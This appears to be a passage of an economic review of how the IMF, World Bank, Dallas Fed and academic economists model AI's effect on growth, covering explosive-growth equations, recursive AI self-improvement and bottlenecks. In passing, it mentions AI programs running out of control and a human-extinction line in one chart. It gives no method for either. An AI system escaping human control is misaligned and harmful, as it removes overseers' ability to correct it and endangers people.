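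### The IMF's market correction

The IMF has estimated the damage from an AI disappointment in more detail than the gains from an AI success. In January 2026 it calculated that a sharp reassessment of AI profits could cut world growth by roughly 0.4 percentage points, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* added that investors could lose money even if AI delivered its productivity gains, because fierce competition might push down AI companies' profits while their customers benefited.

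The October scenario starts with disappointment over productivity or profits. AI companies cut investment sharply and American shares drop by 20%, according to Mint. By 2028, world GDP is 1.1% lower and American output 1.8% lower, according to the news report *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). Asian output falls by 1.7%, almost as much as American output, because Asia makes much of the AI equipment. Trade in AI goods grew by 29% between 2023 and 2025, while all world trade grew by 8.3%.

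The 1.1% is almost certainly a fall in the level of output, although Mint describes it as a fall in growth. The chart of the results in the October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) is titled "Impact of Scenarios on the Level of GDP". A 1.1% fall in the level equals about four months of world growth at the IMF's forecast pace for 2027. If the loss built up evenly over 2027 and 2028, growth would be about half a point lower in each of those years and could then recover. A permanent cut of 1.1 points to the growth rate would leave output more than 10% lower after a decade.

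凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, says growth in 2028 could be up to 1.3 points lower. This is consistent with the 1.1% only if the boom is still running in 2027 and lifts output slightly above the baseline before the crash.

Petya Koeva Brooks of the IMF's research department thought that even this crash scenario was unlikely to bring growth down to levels associated with a global recession. The crash is therefore fairly moderate. If AI added 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, the top of the IMF's range, it would raise world output by 1.6% over two years, more than the crash would take away.

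Besides a crash, the IMF's October scenarios included an optimistic one, described by 凤凰网, in which AI raises productivity, growth is strong and inflation stays under control. In another, AI performs as promised but chipmakers can't meet demand, so inflation and interest rates rise before the productivity gains arrive. The IMF did not say which scenario was most likely. 凤凰网 gives a growth figure only for the crash.

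Economists have much better evidence for estimating the effects of a crash. Share prices have collapsed before, most relevantly in 2000, and economists can estimate from past data roughly how much less households spend when they lose wealth. The scale of the investment also makes a crash worth studying. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, according to 凤凰网, that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year. The IMF has a further reason to study a crash because it lends to countries in financial trouble. Georgieva said the danger was that people would be disappointed when AI did not raise productivity immediately and would pull out, and that this would then become the IMF's problem.

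The IMF lists complex AI programs running out of control and the use of AI in devastating cyberattacks among the events that could shake confidence in the technology. In this scenario, a loss of control matters for the forecast because investors might sell their shares.

### The Dallas Fed's chart

In June 2025, Wynne and Derr published a chart whose two extreme lines show the end of scarcity and human extinction. Both lines come from the idea of a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and the economy and society change rapidly and unpredictably.

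Wynne and Derr call both lines hypothetical and describe no model behind them, so the chart illustrates what an explosion might look like but can't be used to estimate how fast growth would be or what would have to happen first. They say malevolent machines are a staple of science fiction, but add that scientists in the field take the danger seriously enough to call for guidelines.

The rest of the article comes closer to an argument for faster growth. Wynne and Derr cite a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who found that researchers in many fields were producing less for the same effort. AI might reverse this by making ideas easier to find. The early signs they mention are an AI model that predicts protein structures, which won its developers half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, and a Google AI system that helps scientists form hypotheses. They conclude that AI could bring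 a lasting rise in the level of productivity and "perhaps even productivity growth".

Their preferred figure of 0.3 points doesn't reflect that possibility. Goldman's 2023 study gave 0.3 points as the boost from AI that could do only very easy tasks, and the AI systems available in June 2025 could do far more. The figure is a poor guess about what AI can do, though an economist could still defend it as a guess about slow adoption.

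### Korinek's scenarios for human-level AI

Eighteen months earlier, the IMF had published a more serious treatment, *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek 2023), in its magazine *Finance & Development*. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked policymakers to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can learn and perform any intellectual task a person can.

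He began by asking whether there is a limit to how complex a task the human brain can handle. Since the Industrial Revolution, machines have taken over simple tasks and people have moved on to more complex ones. If there is no limit, this can continue indefinitely. But the brain is a physical system that processes information, and it may have a limit. In that case, AI that keeps improving will eventually be able to do the most complex work people can do, and displaced workers will have no harder tasks to move to.

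Korinek turned these possibilities into three scenarios:

- Business as usual: AI automates some mental work, and the people it displaces find new and, on average, more productive jobs.
- AGI in 20 years: AI gradually becomes able to do all human work by about 2043. Korinek called this his baseline.
- AGI in five years: the same happens by the end of 2028.

He gave each scenario a probability of more than 10%, while stressing how uncertain he was. AGI can't arrive for the first time on both dates, so his estimates imply a chance of more than 20% that it arrives on one of them. The five-year scenario also falls well within the span of a ten-year budget projection.

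Korinek worked out the economic consequences using a model of automation that he had built with Donghyun Suh. With business as usual, output keeps growing at its familiar pace. In both AGI scenarios it grows much faster, because the number of workers no longer limits production. Wages rise at first in all three scenarios, but in the two with AGI they collapse as machines become able to do the last remaining tasks. Replacing scarce labour with machines causes both the faster growth and the fall in wages, so Korinek thought governments should be able to compensate workers out of the gains.

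The article describes growth as much faster but gives no rate, and Korinek presented his chart as an illustration, not a precise prediction. The model assumes an efficient economy with competitive wages. In practice, regulation, slow-moving organisations or shortages of chips could delay AGI's effects, and societies might choose to keep people in some jobs, such as priests, judges and lawmakers.

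Korinek also advised governments to test their tax systems, safety nets and financial rules against every scenario, and to appoint teams of experts to regularly update the probabilities. The IMF took up the first suggestion two years later with his help.

### The IMF workshop

In December 2025 the IMF held a two-day workshop with the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, which Korinek leads. On the second day, about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts discussed two scenarios in small groups. They first assumed governments would do nothing new, then considered how governments might respond. Barhoumi and colleagues published the results in April 2026.

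Both scenarios assume that AI reaches the level of human experts within five years and that by the early 2030s it can technically do most mental and physical tasks, with the help of robots. These timelines follow those of the heads of leading AI companies, and Barhoumi and colleagues acknowledge that they are much faster than those implied by median economic forecasts. The organisers fixed these assumptions so that participants could concentrate on how quickly the technology would spread.

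In the "baseline diffusion" scenario, AI spreads slowly. Countries restrict it, workers resist it, and licensing and safety rules keep people in many jobs. In 2027 investors lose patience with disappointing returns, and companies that borrowed to build data centres get into difficulty.

In the "runaway diffusion" scenario, few rules slow AI's spread, and AI agents help to speed it up. AI works in finance, health care and education with minimal human supervision, and some companies have no employees. Robots build more robots. Many people still have paid work, but employers increasingly regard them as optional.

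Barhoumi and colleagues don't give a growth rate for either scenario, even in the appendix that sets out their assumptions. They say that AI raises productivity and output over five years in both scenarios, and raises them more in the runaway case. The omission is striking because robots building robots is a form of the capital feedback loop that can make growth explode.

Acemoglu's method gives a rough idea of the missing number. Worked out in full, it gives a gain of 133% if AI does all human work at no cost, or about 18% a year over five years. Growth in the runaway scenario could be lower, because people still hold jobs in it and AI isn't free, or higher, because the calculation leaves out the additional robots. The scenario's assumptions are consistent with growth well above anything in the World Bank's box, but whether it would reach 30% depends on how quickly robots can multiply.

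There was a reasonable case for leaving out a growth rate. The workshop was meant to find weaknesses in policy, and participants didn't need to agree on a rate to see that revenue from wage taxes would fall and more people would need income support. But finance ministries and central banks need numbers to test their budgets and banks. A ministry could use the IMF's October scenario for this almost immediately, since it specifies a fall in share prices and a loss of output, but could do much less with "runaway diffusion", which has no growth rate.

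Part of the slower scenario later appeared in the IMF's main forecasting document. Ten months after the workshop, the October *Outlook* quantified an AI investment slump much like the one participants had been asked to imagine for 2027. The IMF was already studying a market correction in January, so the workshop may not have been the reason.

### Who wrote these documents, and in whose name

Central bankers have described AI's effects in sweeping terms too, but usually without figures. 凤凰网 reported that Fed chairman Kevin Warsh, at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, said AI might be the most far-reaching change to the American and world economies in his lifetime. Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem called the transition potentially disruptive. When Warsh outlined scenarios in November, he again gave no growth rate for the best case.

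The table compares the World Bank's box with the documents that went beyond it.

| Document | Authors | Most extreme case | Growth rate for that case | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, June 2026 | Two World Bank economists | Record productivity growth worldwide | TFP growth of 2.7% a year | None |
| Wynne and Derr, June 2025 | Two Dallas Fed researchers | End of scarcity, or human extinction | None | Little weight on either |
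| Korinek, December 2023 | University economist | AGI within five years | "Much faster" | More than 10% |
| Barhoumi and colleagues, April 2026 | IMF staff, after a workshop with outside experts | AI replaces most work by the early 2030s | None | None |

The documents that go furthest are also the least official. Korinek wrote as an outside academic. Wynne and Derr's article and the IMF workshop note carry notices that the views are the authors' own. The IMF's disclaimer covers its Executive Board and management, as well as the employers of everyone who attended, including the Federal Reserve Board, Google DeepMind and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Participants also could not quote one another by name. These arrangements probably made it easier for officials to discuss an economy that does not need human workers, but they also mean that nobody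 can cite the discussion as the opinion of the IMF or the Fed.

None of these extreme cases has entered a baseline, and the IMF did not change its range for AI's possible gains after the workshop. This is weak evidence of how convincing the participants found the scenarios, because a few months is a short time to change a forecast and they had set out to explore possibilities.

The IMF has also encountered these ideas largely through a few people. Korinek wrote the 2023 article and helped to organise the workshop two years later. On its first day, Basil Halperin presented research on growth explosions and interest rates written with Korinek, Thomas Houlden and Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report is the source of the 30% threshold. The IMF staff in the audience heard the case for explosive growth from some of the economists who had developed it. In their summary, Barhoumi and colleagues report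 that automated research could produce either bounded or explosive growth, depending on how strongly each advance speeds up the next. They knew of this argument when they wrote their scenarios, so ignorance of it can't explain why the scenarios don't include a growth rate.

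## How do growth models produce explosive growth, and what happens when automated research is left out?

Whether automated research leads to bounded or explosive growth depends on two exponents in the idea production function. One measures how much extra research speeds up discovery, and the other measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### Growth with human researchers

The standard version comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, now one of the leaders of the Federal Reserve's task force on AI. With A for the level of technology and S for research effort, it reads:

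growth rate of A = constant × S^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to extra research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas get to find as technology advances. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once technology is four times as advanced.

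Growth stays steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction rise at the same pace. The top rises at λ times the growth rate of effort, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of technology, so:

long-run growth of A = λ × growth of S / β

With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, a research workforce growing by 1% a year keeps technology growing by 2% a year. If the workforce stops growing, technology still improves, but at a slower and slower rate.

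In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Charles Jones (2025) explained why the number of researchers matters. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same idea. Living standards therefore depend on the total number of ideas, which depends on how many people are looking for them, and in the long run growth follows population. The same reasoning could also explain the steady 2% growth of American incomes. Without electricity or the computer, growth would have slowed as ideas became harder to find. Each may have been the big idea the economy needed to stay on trend, and AI could be another.

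### Growth when AI does the research

Now suppose AI does all the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop in two steps: better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds still better AI systems. The simplest way to put this into the equation is to let research effort rise in proportion to technology. If software becomes twice as efficient, for example, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Replacing S with A gives:

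growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as technology improves. If β is greater than λ, growth fades, even though AI does all the research. If the two are equal, the growth rate is constant.

Take λ = 1 and β = 0.5 again. Each time technology becomes four times as advanced, its growth rate doubles. Starting from 2% a year, growth reaches 4% after 50 years, 8% after another 25 and 16% after another twelve and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years. The general formula is:

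years until infinity = 1 / ((λ − β) × starting growth rate)

If growth starts at 2%, that is 1 / (0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years, compared with 20 years if it starts at 10%. The table compares the 2% case with one in which the difficulty of finding ideas rises much faster (β = 2).

| Years | Growth rate, β = 0.5 | Level of technology, β = 0.5 | Growth rate, β = 2 | Level of technology, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
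| 0 | 2% | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | 1% | 2 |
| 75 | 8% | 16 | 0.8% | 2.5 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 0.7% | 2.8 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 | 0.7% | 3 |

In the explosive case, the economy just looks healthy for the first few decades. A statistician with 50 years of data would see growth rise gradually from 2% to 4% and might attribute it to good policy.

Economists worry more about AI research than about research in general because AI starts from a higher growth rate. World output grows by about 3% a year, while the efficiency of AI software roughly triples each year. With the same two exponents, a technology that starts out tripling every year would reach infinity in less than two years. However, the available estimates of the exponents for AI research are much less favourable to an explosion.

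The assumption that effort rises in proportion to technology is also doubtful, because it treats many mediocre researchers as equivalent to a few brilliant ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, if so, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. More efficient software adds automated researchers, but it doesn't by itself let them do tasks they couldn't do before.

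### What infinity means here

No economy can produce infinite output, so the equation must stop describing the economy before the date when it gives infinite output. It still implies that growth will pass any given rate, including 30% a year, unless something outside the equation intervenes. In the 2% example, growth passes 30% after about 93 years. The economy therefore has explosive growth if the equation holds until year 95, but growth peaks at 5% if it holds only until year 60.

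The date is also very sensitive to the exponents. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 moves it from 100 years away to 500. A model can therefore contain a singularity that has no practical importance for anyone now alive.

The exponents may also change over time. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities become infinite in finite time, from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without growth in human labour or computing power. A self-sustaining acceleration can stop after a while. In their example, software uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, so AI might improve it very quickly, but only by a factor of two. They expect such growth spurts because AI will probably be better at some parts of AI research than at others.

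*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a quantity much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is below 1, the effect of each improvement weakens from one generation of AI systems to the next, and when it is above 1, the effect strengthens. Rising research difficulty can push the number back below 1. The time needed to develop each generation also limits how fast progress can accelerate, because each system must be finished before its improvements can help build the next.

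### Feedback between sectors

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined the claim in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In the simple case that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, recount, a machine's capability improves at a rate that depends on how capable it already is:

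yearly improvement = constant × capability^φ

Capability reaches infinity in finite time if φ (phi) is greater than 1, and its growth rate falls towards zero if φ is less than 1. In the idea production function, φ equals 1 + λ − β, so this is the same condition as before. Good's argument left out the possibility that, even when a machine can design a better machine, each further improvement may be harder than the last, in which case growth does not explode.

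*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides the economy into sectors that do research and benefit from each other's results. A single equation can't show how progress in one field helps another.

As a made-up example, suppose λ is 1 and β is 1.5 in both software and chip design. If AI automates only software research, each doubling of software efficiency doubles research effort but makes further ideas 2.8 times as hard to find, so progress fades. If AI automates research in both fields, then when software and chips both become twice as good, the same budget buys four times as much research, because each chip does twice as many calculations and each piece of research needs half as many. The fourfold increase in research outweighs the 2.8-fold increase in difficulty, so progress accelerates in both fields, although neither could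 have sustained it alone.

Output adds another loop. If AI makes the economy richer, firms and governments can buy more chips and pay for more research. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. To check this, one can make a table of how much a 1% improvement in each technology or stock of capital adds to the yearly progress of every other. The table's largest eigenvalue measures how strongly all the loops reinforce each other, and growth explodes if it is greater than 1. In the example, it is 0.5 for software alone and 1.5 for software and chips together.

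To apply the condition, an economist needs labour's share of income, the strength of diminishing returns in each field of research, and the share of tasks that AI automates in each sector. With estimates from past data, Davidson and colleagues get surprisingly low thresholds:

- If AI automated 8% of the tasks people now do, equally in every sector, the long-run growth rate would double.
- At 13%, growth would become explosive.
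- Automating a task in chip research counts several times as much as automating one in the production of final goods, because diminishing returns have been much weaker in hardware than elsewhere.

In one simulation, AI automates all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years.

The 13% threshold is within the range that task-based estimates already assume. American studies assume that AI will make 5% to 15% of tasks more productive, according to the World Bank, and Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply 30%. With a different model, these economists could have found explosive growth from the same spread of AI. But the figures aren't strictly comparable. Task-based estimates usually assume that people still do the task, with about a quarter less labour, whereas in the model behind the 13% threshold, AI replaces them entirely and firms can buy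 as many AI workers as they can afford. The 13% also includes research tasks, which are a tiny part of GDP and which no exposure figures capture well.

There are good reasons not to take the 13% literally. The calculation assumes that an economy can always make up for slow progress on human tasks by doing more of the automated ones. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, which they consider important. With bottlenecks, growth stays explosive only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. Even without them, growth could take many decades to become explosive in an economy just above the threshold. Machines have surely taken over far more than 13% of the tasks people did in 1870, yet American growth has stayed close to 2%.

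In these models, fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, Trammell and Korinek find in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not cause it alone.

In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought estimates how likely each loop is to sustain accelerating AI progress without the others. Its estimates, which are judgements rather than measurements, are about 50% for software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. It makes sense that chip production ranks highest, because doubling the number of chip factories doubles the number of chips without any new ideas. But factories take years to build, so this loop is probably also the slowest.

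### What the institutions leave out

Neither a task-based estimate nor CBO's growth model contains an idea production function, so neither can reveal explosive growth, whatever the true values of λ and β.

Some institutional authors discuss faster discovery but put no figure on it. Kose and Stamm of the World Bank write that one reason estimates differ is "whether AI generates a one-time improvement or sustained productivity growth". An idea production function would address this question, but they left AI-driven discovery out of their scenarios.

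At the Dallas Fed, Wynne and Derr came close to the equation when they discussed the falling productivity of researchers, which β measures. But their figure of 0.3 points a year would be the same even if AI made ideas easier to find, because Goldman calculated it from existing jobs.

Barhoumi and colleagues discuss accelerated research most fully, in an IMF workshop note. They write that AI affects growth by automating tasks, making people more productive at the tasks they keep, and accelerating research. They cite Davidson and co-authors, but add that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable because research faces diminishing returns and someone has to check the results. They don't quantify any of this in their scenarios.

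Leaving out automated research can matter even if growth never explodes. Suppose TFP has been growing by 1% a year, λ is 1, and AI suddenly doubles research effort in every field. TFP growth jumps to 2%, then gradually falls back as ideas get harder to find. After ten years, TFP is 9% higher than it would have been if β is 2, and 10% higher if β is 0.5. Either gain is larger than Aghion and Bunel's central estimate of 6.8% and more than ten times Acemoglu's 0.7%. Because effort doubles only once, it raises the level of TFP but not its long-run growth rate.

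However, doubling research effort in every field would be difficult. Benjamin Jones (2025) uses a framework for comparing fields of research to show that AI's contribution depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. If a project needs every step and AI makes half the work instantaneous, the project takes half as long. For research to double across the economy, AI would have to speed up work this much in medicine, farming and engineering as well as in software.

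The example also assumes that firms use every new idea at once. Acemoglu's stated reason for leaving out new science was this kind of delay. He accepted that AI could change the process of science but thought large advances of that sort unlikely within the ten years his estimate covers. This argument is strong for much of the economy, because a drug that AI discovers in 2026 still has to pass clinical trials, and a new material needs factories to make it.

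Acemoglu's argument is weaker for AI research. A company can put a better algorithm into use within months and, as Charles Jones pointed out, serve it to billions of people soon afterwards. The argument is also only about when the gains arrive, so it doesn't support low estimates for later years. Acemoglu's ten-year estimate ends around 2034. The World Bank's scenarios run five years longer, so a forecaster who leaves new science out of them needs another reason.

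### How strong is the loop in 2026?

AI companies now use AI throughout their own research, so economists have begun to measure the resulting feedback loop. In the most careful attempt so far, Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. The lead author works at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems. Halperin, a co-author, also helped to write the paper on explosive growth in many sectors, so scepticism about the loop is unlikely to explain the result.

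They compare three quantities. The first is the return to research, λ/β, which equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort when growth is steady. The efficiency of AI software has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments. The ratio is therefore about 1, the borderline between growth that accelerates and growth that fades.

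The second is how much more capable AI systems become when software gets more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one scale. A threefold gain in efficiency raises the index by about 7 points. The third is how much research effort a more capable system adds.

For the loop to sustain itself, a threefold gain in efficiency has to triple research effort without new staff or chips. Spread over 7 points, that requires about 15% more research effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make the company's whole research effort about 15% more productive.

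Anthropic's own reports imply a smaller gain. Its engineers estimated in 2026 that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown any gain in engineering work. If there was none, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a threefold gain in efficiency would not quite double research effort, and each round of progress would be smaller than the last unless companies also added people and chips.

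The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over the 16 points is only about 4% per point. Faster coding also speeds up only the human work in research, while experiments still need computing power.

Other inputs change the result in the opposite direction. The required effort also depends on how fast AI software gets more efficient, and estimates of that vary widely. The table holds everything else in the calculation constant.

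| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Source of the estimate | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and co-authors, 2024, used in the calculation | 15% |
| 3.5 times | Whitfill and co-authors, 2025 | 13% |
| 10 times | Ho, 2026 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9% from Anthropic's survey would already be enough, but METR's figures would not. The conclusion that the loop is too weak is therefore reasonable but fragile, because it depends on choosing a threefold gain over a tenfold one. Outsiders can't settle that choice because AI companies have published little about the computing power behind their newer models.

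An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose Claude had doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

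They list several company figures that point in that direction:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by AI, its Claude Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

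All three are signs of heavier use or better judgement, but none measures how much faster research goes. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and a hundredfold increase could be from a very low starting level. The companies also have a commercial interest in showing that their systems are useful. In tests, AI systems generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they still fail most of the harder debugging tasks.

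Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates a higher return to research. It finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put λ/β above 1. If so, progress would accelerate once AI could do all the research, even with a fixed number of chips. The two results are compatible, because Eth and Davidson consider full automation, while Cunningham and co-authors ask how much AI helps now. Both calculations assume that the past relationship between effort and progress would hold for automated researchers.

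Studying one company at a time may understate how much AI speeds up its own development. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, improvements that spread between organisations can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. A method that one company publishes, or that employees take to a competitor, helps other companies build their next systems faster.

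Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities, which is the most important distinction in their work for growth forecasts. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at the work that makes up most of GDP. AI gets a great deal of practice at improving algorithms because computers can check whether a new algorithm runs faster much more quickly than they can check whether a hospital treats its patients better. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research needs only the narrow capability, so if only that capability improves, AI research could accelerate for some time without changing the growth figures.

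Progress in AI has had little effect on the rest of the economy so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. That is several times CBO's figure, but no higher than an ordinary task-based estimate.

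## Are there good economic reasons to expect no explosion?

An economist can know every model in the last section and still expect growth to stay ordinary, usually because they expect bottlenecks. How much bottlenecks hold back output depends on how easily people can replace one thing with another.

### If half the economy became free

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, the elasticity is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of it relative to the other. At zero, buyers use the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1, they spend a constant share of their money on each. Below 1, even a very large amount of one input can't make up for a shortage of the other.

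Suppose half of output comes from tasks that AI makes free and half from tasks it can't do. With an elasticity of 0.5, the standard formula is:

1 / output = ½ × (1 / automated tasks) + ½ × (1 / other tasks)

Both quantities start at 1, so output is 1. If AI then supplies the automated tasks without limit, the first term falls to zero, leaving 1 / output = ½. Output has then doubled to 2, and no further improvement in AI can raise it.

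The doubling assumes that the people and equipment AI replaces do nothing else. If they all move to the remaining tasks and work equally well there, the quantity of those tasks rises to 2 and output rises to 4. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes in a simple calculation of this kind that nothing moves. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which reviews the arguments on both sides, assumes that everything does. The table shows output under both assumptions. Output is multiplied by (1 / remaining share), with an exponent of σ / (1 − σ) if nothing moves and an exponent of 1 / (1 − σ) if everything does, where σ is the elasticity.

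| Share of output made free | Elasticity | Output if nothing moves | Output if everything moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| Half | 0.3 | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| 95% | 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 95% | 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |

The realistic case lies somewhere between the last two columns, because an accountant can retrain as a carer but an office tower is hard to convert into a hospital. The assumption about how easily labour and capital move between sectors matters at least as much as the elasticity, which economists debate far more.

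Each of these gains is a one-time rise in the level of output, so it produces explosive growth only if it arrives quickly. For growth to average 30% a year, a doubling has to happen within 2.6 years, a fourfold gain within about five and a 72-fold gain within about 16. Bottlenecks therefore rule out an explosion only if automation is slow or a large share of tasks can't be done by AI.

### Weak links

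Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to these weak links.

Computers provide some of the best evidence that weak links matter. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were above 1, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on computing as it became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti settle on 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu use a published range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour,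 because firms also replace labour by automating new tasks. These estimates all come from ordinary changes in prices and may not hold when AI makes a task free.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in production and research. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and incomes become infinite around 2060. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in this faster simulation at 13% by 2040, but he expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

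The slow simulation supports the institutions' baselines, but the fast one exceeds all their upper scenarios within a few years. Both rely on uncertain historical data. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in each period. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

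The main reply is that if AI does every task, no weak link remains. Jones and Tonetti agree, and in their simulations growth explodes only once machines take over the last tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu add that steady automation would produce most of its growth near the end. In a made-up example with an elasticity of 0.5, AI makes another 1% of the original tasks free each year, and everyone moves to the remaining tasks.

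| Years since the start | Tasks left for people | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2% |
| 50 | 50% | 4% |
| 80 | 20% | 11% |
| 92 | 8% | 31% |

For decades, this economy looks much like America's. A forecaster who had watched growth stay between 2% and 4% for 50 years would have good evidence of weak links but none against an explosion. But if people permanently kept doing the last 10% of tasks, growth would peak at about 21% and then stop.

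The outcome therefore depends heavily on the last tenth of tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest these could include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. People may also want humans to do some jobs however good the machines are. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this is true of 5% to 10% of current tasks, but calculate that output could still rise at least a thousandfold. They use an elasticity of 0.7, but with Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 the gain would be 27-fold to 72-fold. Davidson suggests firms could also reorganise their work to avoid some of the tasks AI can't do.

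### Bottlenecks in research

Benjamin Jones applies the same reasoning to research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, attributes the bottlenecks he describes to Baumol's cost disease, which works across the steps of a research project much as it does across industries.

If AI can do half the steps in research in unlimited amounts and the elasticity is 0.5, research effort doubles, or quadruples if scientists move to the remaining steps. By the last section's calculation, a single doubling in every field would leave TFP only about 10% higher after a decade. So research bottlenecks are a strong argument against explosive growth in the near future. The argument is weaker if AI can also plan and run experiments, work that people still had to do after electricity and computers gave them better tools.

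Growth might also explode without any new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which technology doesn't improve but firms can build more AI workers. They estimate that enough computing to match one person would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that cost, growth exceeds 30% a year if the economy saves at least a fifth of its income, which is a normal saving rate.

That estimate depends on how much computing it takes to match a human brain. If it takes ten times as much as assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. Computing hardware was halving in price about every two and a half years, which would offset the tenfold increase in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots and assumes that demand for chips doesn't push up their price.

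Erdil and Besiroglu concede that adding workers may not be enough for explosive growth. When a country's population and output both double, people are no richer on average. AI workers would have to produce more for each person, and if people soon had enough of existing goods, growth would again depend on new ideas. They reply that most people have a far lower standard of living than the richest, so the economy could grow a lot by producing more of what already exists.

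### Physical work

Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania argue that physical work limits the gains from cheap intelligence. Even if an architect's work were free, someone would still have to lay the bricks. Barhoumi and colleagues report that participants in the IMF workshop also listed limits on productivity, including energy, capital and tasks that need someone physically present.

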